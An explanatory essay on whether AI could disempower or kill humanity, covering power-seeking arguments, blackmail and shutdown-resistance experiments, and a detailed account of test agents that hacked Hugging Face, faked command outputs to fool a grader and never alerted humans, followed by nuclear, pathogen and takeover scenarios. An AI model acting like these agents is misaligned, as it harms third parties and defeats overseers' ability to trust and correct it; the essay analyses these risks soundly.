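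Thorstad suggests that a misaligned agent would have to go wrong in a more extreme way to want to disempower humanity. It might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh even a catastrophe. He sees no example of goal misgeneralisation so far that comes close to either. However, the key-collecting agent could not show how much it cared about people, because there were none in its maze. An open-ended goal also makes the second failure easier to imagine, since an agent that could gain a million points by taking over would not give up that chance to save 10 points.

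Tarsney is more sympathetic than Gallow or Thorstad to the claim that power is a convergent means. He defends it, but shows that it often fails to predict what an agent will do. For example, someone choosing between running a shipping company and running a laboratory could not say which gave more power without knowing what they wanted to do with it. Tarsney proves that any measure on which power is useful across goals will leave some options unranked.

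The problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controls everything can have both the ships and the laboratory, so agents with very different goals would have a reason to seek that control, provided the attempt didn't have too great a downside. Convergence is therefore a poor guide to how a system will behave if it could at most embezzle some money, but a better guide if it could defeat all human opposition. So Carlsmith was right to make his premises conditional on one another, because whether an agent would try to take over depends partly on whether it could. Tarsney remains unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, since developers may be able to train such tendencies away.

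An agent that wants more freedom from human control also has options short of conquest. Clark writes that an agent facing possible human intervention can comply, make itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, influence the people in charge, or remove them. Removing them has the greatest drawbacks for any system that still needs people to supply its electricity and repair its hardware. A system that hospitals and payrolls depend on might be practically impossible to switch off, even if it has never threatened anyone.

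### Power over people without killing them

More motives could lead an AI system to disempower people than to kill them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states. A state may seek power without wanting to wipe out all its rivals, because it also gives some weight to the welfare of the people who live in them. AI systems might likewise want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. Even slight concern for people could lead an agent to spare them if keeping them alive took few resources, even if that concern wasn't enough to make it give up control.

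Clark argues that much greater concern for people might not protect their control either. If an agent's goal truly requires people to flourish, killing them would defeat it. (A goal that merely mentions people may not be enough, since a world with no humans would satisfy "minimise human suffering".) But the agent could still want to manipulate the few people able to stop it, if it thought their interference did more harm than good. Suppose it adds up the welfare of eight billion people, and a thousand of them can switch it off. Even if it counts manipulation as a serious harm to each of those thousand, it is harming only one person in eight million. It might consider that harm justified if it prevented a single badly judged shutdown of the world's hospitals.

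The calculation changes if the agent treats manipulating anyone as forbidden, whatever the benefits, counts living under a ruler nobody can remove as a harm to all eight billion people, or believes that its overseers are often right. So developers who want people to stay in charge cannot just give an AI system a goal that includes human welfare. They also have to make it value people's ability to overrule it, even when it is confident that people are making a mistake.

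## Have real AI systems behaved this way?

AI systems have already shown some of this behaviour, but none of the best-documented cases shows all of it. The closest case was in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents worked together for days, often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and never alerted a human. Yet almost everything they did served the narrow purpose of getting a passing score on a test.

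Alignment researchers fear an agent that has a goal of its own, different from the one people gave it, and pursues that goal from one task to the next. This agent would also seek more power than any assigned task requires and be indifferent to the harm it does. A system can have one of these traits without the others. For example, a builder who knocks down a neighbour's wall to finish your extension on time is indifferent to harm, but he isn't seeking power.

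### Blackmail and shutdown tests

Before 2026, most of the evidence came from staged situations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed language models in a fictional company where they faced replacement. In passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reports blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Models from every major developer Anthropic tested did something of this kind at least some of the time. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

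The behaviour appeared in models from competing companies, so one company's training mistake is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was a way to prevent an imminent event. Their experiment shows what models may do under that sort of pressure, and provides little evidence of how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The evidence is mainly the *chain of thought*, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. A model that writes out a plan for blackmail and then carries it out has done something more organised than make a slip. But it might still be continuing a story about a threatened machine in the way such stories usually go. That would not require a stable goal of survival, though it would be dangerous in an agent with access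 to real email.

These experiments show indifference to harm more clearly than the other three marks. They did not test persistence, because the models were reacting to an imminent threat. Anthropic says its blackmail experiments did not explore whether a model might act much earlier, against someone who is not yet a threat.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. In the tests, which Schlatter and colleagues describe in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model worked through a series of questions. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next question would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems, in some situations, and may be difficult to eliminate.

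Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain much of the result. A model that has a list of questions to answer, and is then told that a shutdown is coming, may treat the shutdown as an obstacle to the job rather than an order. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because an agent that removes an off switch to finish its work is exactly what Omohundro and Clark describe. But if clearer wording is enough to stop this behaviour, the incentive to avoid shutdown can't be very strong.

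*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also notes that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It distinguishes the modest claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that some future systems will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The tests support the modest claim. Supporting the second would require showing that a model which bypasses a shutdown script to answer more questions would also resist when the stakes were enormous and everyone's wishes were clear.

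### Steady pursuit or a hot mess?

A lethal optimiser would have to pursue its goal consistently, because an agent whose goal changed from day to day would struggle to carry out a plan against humanity. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether the failures of current models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like incoherence. Several of them work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

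They generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a single test, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If the model fails every time, all of its error is bias, and its incoherence is zero. If it passes half the time, its error is 0.5, made up of 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance, so its incoherence is 50 per cent.

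Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their failures became. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably more incoherent. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt at a question about disconnecting it.

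Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, they became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser taking steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

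This is some of the best experimental evidence against the fear, but it covers less than it seems to, because the measure counts any rare event as incoherence, even a purposeful one. If a model behaves well in nineteen attempts out of twenty and blackmails somebody in the twentieth, 95 per cent of its error would count as variance under the scoring used for the program above.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe their rewards were not seriously misspecified. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. People who fear that an AI will have the wrong goal are mostly worried about this situation, which the experiment did not test.

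Noise can also be reduced. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They point out that an agent in the real world usually can't do this because it can't undo its actions and try again, but they expect other kinds of error correction to help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could correct errors by checking each other's results and taking over each other's unfinished work.

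### What happened at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began a round of tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure its models' full hacking ability. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which were allowed to run for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

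*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two of METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

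Many of the exercises had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified weakness cannot be used to solve 30 to 40 per cent of them. OpenAI's technical report counts 198 exercises, or 22 per cent, that no model has ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents later discussed with one another.

Agents given impossible exercises tended to look for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared system that OpenAI provided for installing software. That evening, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

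The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. They divided up the work, named owners for shared resources and vetoed one another's riskier proposals. One agent took over the notes of another that was running out of budget, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

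Within hours of setting up the board, agents also worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to examine their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and got full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on schemes to fool the grader they expected.

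Those schemes led to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents hoped its private data would contain clues about the grader. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for some hours, more than 90 per cent took part.

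According to OpenAI, by 13 July the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face then shut them out. Most of the agents involved in the attack, including the main coordinators, had already stopped early on 12 July. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs but doesn't know what, so nobody knows what they would have finally submitted.

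### What were the agents trying to achieve?

METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and sorted the reasons that appeared in their chains of thought. Most had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
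| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the grader, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were pursuing a score. Misunderstanding the rules could explain why an agent looks up an answer, but presumably not why it studies how to deceive its examiner.

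METR found that agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and it found no case of an agent concluding that the hacking was part of the exercise. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on, giving the justification "task impossible, peers doing it." The transcripts don't support some of the more forgiving early coverage. In late July, a month before METR's report came out, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not even have considered their work to be cheating.

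Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. This claim is better supported. One agent noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using stolen credentials. Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. A third proposed using an account on a machine the agents had hacked to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. It dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

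Although these scruples could stop an agent from sending an email, they rarely stopped an intrusion, and METR found that ethical concerns seldom made much difference to what agents did. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human about what other agents were doing, and none did. Some wrote that it was not their task, or that they had no way to report it, though they did not look for one. Others raised the problem on the message board, as if the other agents were the right ones to report it to.

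The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent faked a command's displayed form or its output. The successful cases METR found were all small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated grader. Agents tried to mislead people much less often, although some submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions.

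This evidence has a serious weakness. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR's investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR warns that its account may therefore be too charitable about deception, or may exaggerate how well the attacking agents coordinated. METR did not catch its AI readers lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. The counts of motives are rough, but the broad facts are more reliable because they also rest on OpenAI's logs and Hugging Face's own investigation.

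### How rewards encouraged the behaviour

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the training had been rewarding similar conduct for some time. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way.

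These are cases of reward misspecification, like the boat that went in circles collecting points. But the boat learned a trick that worked in one game, whereas these models may have learned something closer to a general policy of looking for a way round when the permitted route is blocked. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe systems that the agents were not supposed to touch also became more common in a run that produced the main model.

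Cooperation between agents developed in a similar way. OpenAI trained its models to divide up work with copies of themselves through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to situations where the tool was unavailable. In May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the shared software system asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. During one of the main model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing restricted data, rose sharply.

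OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. This plausibly explains why 700 agents attacked one company in one week, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the underlying tendency. By OpenAI's own measurements, that tendency was growing during training, and it had produced message boards two months earlier.

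Other companies' agents have shown the same tendency as OpenAI's. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which the big AI companies' agents defied what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. In its report on Hugging Face, METR mentions that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and refers to the UK AI Security Institute's account of unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests. The 44 incidents show that the behaviour has happened more than once, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many millions of runs were uneventful.

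Rewarding a model for cheating may also affect how it behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. The same thing could have happened to OpenAI's research model, but METR did not check, because its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Overreach or an early stage?

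On one reading, the agents were like the builder who knocked down the wall. They had an impossible job and went to absurd lengths to get it marked as done. On the other reading, this is what the early stages of the feared pattern would look like. More capable agents with a longer-term goal would seek access and deceive their overseers in much the same way, and would be far harder to stop. Much of the evidence fits both readings, so it helps to go through the four marks.

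The agents had a goal of their own only in a weak sense. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could hack, and they tried to pass the test without demonstrating that ability. But the score they sought was OpenAI's own measure of success. Nothing in the transcripts suggests a hidden aim like the paperclips in Carlsmith's example of a schemer.

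The agents' help for one another is harder to explain as eagerness to complete an assigned task. Some agents carried out risky experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. Others recruited volunteers for these experiments and pressured the reluctant ones. In one case, an agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give up its run, was told to sacrifice it, and agreed after reasoning that it had almost no chance of passing anyway. No exercise required any of this, but it doesn't look like private ambition either. The most likely explanation is that training in teamwork carried over to a situation where nobody wanted it, which is also what OpenAI suggests about the message boards. That would make the behaviour closer to goal misgeneralisation than to overreach or scheming.

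The evidence on persistence is mixed. Individual agents worked for days without giving up, and projects outlived the agents that had started them. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software system. A group of agents can therefore retain a capability even though each member soon stops running. But the agents that regained access were in another evaluation run, and there is no sign that any agent carried on with the attack after moving on to unrelated work, such as booking a holiday.

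This persistence is also evidence against the view that AI systems become incoherent on long tasks. The agents made many mistakes. Besides imagining a grader, they made confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would restart, and several seem to have crashed their own runs in experiments. Even so, hundreds of them kept working towards the same few objectives for days. The caveat that Hägele and colleagues attached to their results fits this case well, because training had rewarded the wrong thing and the agents could correct each other's errors.

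The agents acquired power beyond what anyone had authorised. When OpenAI cleaned up, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Believers in instrumental convergence can fairly say they predicted this, since even the modest goal of passing a test led agents to seek access to more systems. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample expressed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and many lacked a clear idea of how the attack would help them.

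The agents' use of this power favours the milder reading. The coordinator that had handed out hundreds of assignments was looking for a possible connection between Hugging Face's systems and its exercise. When other agents found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Some agents that discovered their stolen credentials no longer worked just reported it or waited. An agent that valued long-term control would have had reason to keep that control and conceal it. However, agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's software system on 13 July, and METR could not tell what, if anything, they did with it.

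Indifference to harm is the mark that fits best, though the agents were not completely indifferent. They could recognise an ethical problem and describe it accurately, but in most cases they then set it aside for a small chance of a better score. This is relevant to the hope, discussed by Thorstad, that an imperfectly aligned agent would still care enough about people to be deterred from doing something terrible. The harm in July was theft and intrusion, not injury, so it did not severely test the agents' concern for people, but they gave very little weight to a company's right not to be hacked.

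The evidence against scheming is much stronger. A schemer would try to look trustworthy to the people overseeing it. These agents wrote their plans to cheat in their chains of thought, which OpenAI could read, and did not try to disguise them. They focused on deceiving a grader and almost ignored the humans. This behaviour fits overreach and is very hard to reconcile with a treacherous turn, at least for these models. It would be less reassuring if later models learned to leave such plans out of their chains of thought.

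After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround its public products. If a few paragraphs of instructions make that much difference, the behaviour probably does not come from a deep and stable goal. But the result does not settle the matter, because an agent that was biding its time would also behave better when its instructions suggested that people cared about the rules. Hubinger's view in September was that the risk from present models is low, which is compatible with either explanation.

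The most useful test would be to offer the same agents a better score for doing something much worse. METR did not investigate whether they would have accepted. METR has called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, according to The Decoder, but its investigators could not run the research model in this case because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

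## Could an AI kill everyone, given the weapons that already exist?

An AI that fired every nuclear weapon in the world might kill billions of people, but probably not everyone. Engineered diseases seem more likely to cause extinction, although an attacker would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves. At present, an AI that killed most of humanity would also lose the workers who keep its computers running. People who still expect extinction reply that an AI in control of the world could wait until it no longer needed those workers. Some add that a superintelligence would use a weapon nobody has thought of.

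### The world's nuclear arsenals

An AI would not have to invent a weapon to cause mass death, because nine countries already have nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that those countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use. Most of the others were retired warheads that Russia and the United States were gradually dismantling. Armed forces had deployed about 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads with missiles and aircraft, and kept the rest in central storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

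Someone who took control of every launch system at once could therefore fire at most about 4,000 warheads straight away. People would first have to take the rest out of storage and load them. Kristensen and Korda also assume that armed forces mainly use AI in nuclear command for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, rather than for deciding whether to launch. They can't be sure, because governments keep these systems secret.

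The number of nuclear weapons peaked at over 70,000 in the 1980s and has since fallen a long way, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025). It may soon rise again. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that dismantling is slowing while the deployment of new weapons speeds up. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

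In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* objects that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple and encourages all-or-nothing thinking. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expects an AI disaster to unfold like a missile strike. But scientists have spent decades estimating how many people nuclear arsenals could kill, and those estimates still help answer the narrower question of whether existing weapons could kill everyone.

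### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Rain normally washes soot from burning cities out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but a very intense fire can push it into the stratosphere, where there is no rain and it can stay for years. The soot would block sunlight and cool the ground, an effect scientists call nuclear winter, and crops would fail thousands of miles from the nearest explosion.

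In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated how much food would remain after six possible nuclear wars. In the largest, 4,400 warheads explode over cities in the United States, Russia, China and four other countries, each with six or seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (100 kilotons). The explosions kill 360 million people and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Three or four years later, the world's main crops provide about 90 per cent fewer calories than before the war. More than five billion people have no food by the end of the second year. Using the same method, they estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 250 to 500 explosions would kill more than two billion people.

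These figures depend on how people would behave. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, which increases the number who starve. They also assumed that people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country would distribute its food to keep as many people alive as possible. Real governments would probably do worse. But the largest war would require 4,400 warheads, more than were deployed in total in January 2026, so some would have to come from storage.

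Scientists disagree most about the soot. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Xia's results with those of Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predict that less soot would form and spread, with milder effects. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally don't. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their scientists' judgement, since a country has less use for a first strike if the resulting famine would also kill its own people. He may be right about the incentives, but they don't show whose estimate of the soot is correct.

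A National Academies committee reviewed the evidence at the request of the US Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not choose between the rival estimates. Scientists broadly agree that the climate would cool if a large amount of soot reached the stratosphere, but they don't know how much would get there. The committee found that scientists lack good information on how much flammable material a modern city contains, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, and when separate fires would merge into a firestorm. It also thought that many earlier studies had assumed far too many warheads. It suggested that future studies of a major war assume 2,000, less than half the number in Xia's largest case.

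Forest fires provide a little direct evidence. In 2017 in Canada, and in 2019 and 2020 in Australia, sunlight heated smoke from large fires and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it remained for months. Xia and colleagues say this gives them more confidence in their simulations. But the smoke contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the largest war they simulated produces 7,500 times as much. So the fires support the claim that smoke can rise this way, but they don't support any particular estimate for burning cities. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which considers what people could eat after such a war, says there are no empirical data on how severe a nuclear winter would be. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

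The dispute over soot matters a lot for how many people would die, but much less for whether anyone would survive. The countries in Xia's study had 6.7 billion people in 2010, so at least a billion would survive the second year even in the largest war. Australia would have more food per person than most countries, because the model predicts that its wheat would grow well or suffer only small losses. The real toll could be higher, since the famine estimates leave out fallout and wrecked infrastructure. Still, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They are more worried that it would leave people unable to cope with whatever happened next.

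### From billions of deaths to extinction

LeCun considers doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The comparison is less informative than it sounds, because a nuclear holocaust would probably leave many survivors. Past epidemics show that mass death can fall far short of extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. After Europeans reached the Americas, epidemics killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population, but millions of the survivors' descendants are alive today.

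The table below applies several death rates to a world of eight billion people. The range for nuclear war depends on whether Xia's estimate of starvation deaths already includes the people killed by the explosions.

| Case | Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza of 1918 | 1–5% | 7.6–7.9 billion |
| Xia's largest nuclear war, with famine | 80–85% | 1.2–1.6 billion |
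| Epidemics in the Americas | 90% | 800 million |
| Imaginary disease, 99.99% lethal | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| Imaginary disease, 99.9999% lethal | 99.9999% | 8,000 |

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, a thousand times fewer than one that killed 90 per cent. The example comes from Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. He thinks even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To reduce 800,000 survivors to 8,000, an attacker would have to kill 99 of every 100, including the people who were hardest to reach, on remote islands and perhaps in submarines.

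Survivors would still need to find food and one another. If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people everywhere, a city of nine million would have 900 left, many of them too old or too young to farm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include whether people can still recover among the factors that determine how severe an AI catastrophe would be. Someone who shares that concern might put the minimum number of survivors needed well above a few thousand. But even if it were a million, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99 per cent of people to leave fewer than that, a far larger share than in any of the historical cases.

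ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. The pandemic would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost everyone it reached. Experts disagree more about deliberately engineered diseases. Two researchers judged extinction from such a disease extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at about 1 in 30. An AI system much better than humans at biology could increase this risk, though neither estimate measures by how much.

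### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 a RAND team led by Vermeer published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether it would want to. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team ignored anything short of complete extinction, including the collapse of civilisation.

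They began with nuclear weapons and found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with them. Vermeer says that even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn, it would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. He says there are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation. He expects some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter, and might be able to rebuild the population.

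The team did think AI could contribute to a nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways they considered: a government could deliberately involve an AI system in its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could break into the control systems. An AI could deceive them without controlling any missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI that faked such a warning would need the officer on duty to believe it. Korda warns in SIPRI's announcement that leaders in some authoritarian nuclear states may not get accurate information in a crisis, which would make deception easier.

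The team could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, or rule it out. They thought it was probably possible to engineer an attack with nearly 100 per cent lethality. The main obstacle to extinction was that communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, and the AI would then have to find and kill them another way.

The climate result was the most surprising. The team thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. They were less sure what AI would add, because someone would have to run an enormous industrial operation and hide it from international monitoring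 for long enough to succeed.

From these scenarios, they worked out four things that an AI would need:

1. It would have to aim at human extinction.
2. It would have to control the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep what it was doing hidden.
4. It would have to keep operating without people to maintain it.

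Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that has them all, perhaps without meaning to. His position is therefore milder than the article's subtitle suggests, which is that a little maths will show extinction "wouldn't be that easy". He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits, but he supports AI safety research, better monitoring for pandemics, and limits on nuclear weapons and the most dangerous greenhouse gases.

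The study probably underestimates the danger in one respect, because it mostly assesses the methods separately. An attacker who used several together would not need any one of them to kill everyone. The team acknowledged this, and added that survivors of one catastrophe would be less able to withstand the next, even a natural one. A billion people living through a nuclear winter, for example, would struggle to cope with a new disease. However, the AI would have to control and conceal each extra operation, and a nuclear war would probably wreck the factories and transport it needed for anything else.

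### What would keep the AI running?

An AI system depends on people to make, power and maintain its hardware. Its chips need electricity and cooling, and they eventually fail. Power stations need fuel and spare parts, and people have to repair the grid after storms. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, and those factories rely on machines from a single Dutch company with suppliers in many countries. An AI that started a major nuclear war could destroy much of this within hours. A pandemic would take longer, but RAND's team concluded that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

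This would not necessarily stop an AI from attacking. It might misjudge how long it could last, or pursue a goal it expected to complete before the power failed. But if it stopped working when the power did, it could not go after the survivors. An AI that didn't care about its own future could therefore cause mass death more easily than it could cause extinction.

An AI might keep a small part of itself running for years without repairs on a few computers with solar panels. But it would be no threat to people on a distant island unless it could also direct machines that travel, work and fight. To outlast people indefinitely, it would need machines that could mine metals, make chips, generate power and build their own replacements. No company has anything close to that, though robots can do some of these jobs in places that people have designed and maintain for them.

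People would lose this protection if robots became good enough to replace most human workers, and many companies are trying to build such robots for commercial reasons. An AI trying to become independent of people might not need a secret robot programme, since it could help those companies and wait. How long that would take is very uncertain. A superintelligence might design better robots quickly, but somebody would still have to build the factories, and the first ones would need human workers.

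The same dependence affects what we can learn from the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Sceptics can reasonably point out that weapons able to kill billions have existed for decades, at times in much larger numbers than today, and humanity has survived. Guards, procedures and cautious officers have worked so far. Believers can reply that the people in charge of the weapons have had no wish to cause extinction, and have had strong reasons not to start even a smaller war, because their enemies would retaliate. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that the climatic effects of even a successful first strike could threaten the attacker's survival. Ross says scientists now call this "self-assured destruction".

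An AI would not starve in a nuclear winter, so Sagan's reasoning might not deter it. But an AI that still relied on human industry would have a similar reason to avoid nuclear war, because it would lose its power supply. The long absence of nuclear war is therefore weak evidence about an AI that needed neither food nor people, though it is good evidence about leaders who want to live. Because the arsenals already exist, an AI would not have to invent a way of killing billions, but it might be unable to use those weapons, and using them might not kill everyone.

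### Could an AI take its time?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, argues that RAND studied the wrong kind of attack. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. When German bombers hit Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, or roughly 0.01 per cent, and the country surrendered. An attacker might therefore gain control of a country by killing a tiny share of its people, while even Vermeer's imaginary disease, which only 0.01 per cent of people survive, would not cause extinction.

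The Observatory says that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. This is a good answer to the two obstacles that RAND took most seriously. Isolated communities are hard to reach during a fast-moving pandemic, but an AI that stayed in control for centuries could eliminate them one by one. It could also keep human workers until it had machines to replace them. RAND's fourth requirement would then be about the order of events, since the AI would have to become independent of people before it killed them.

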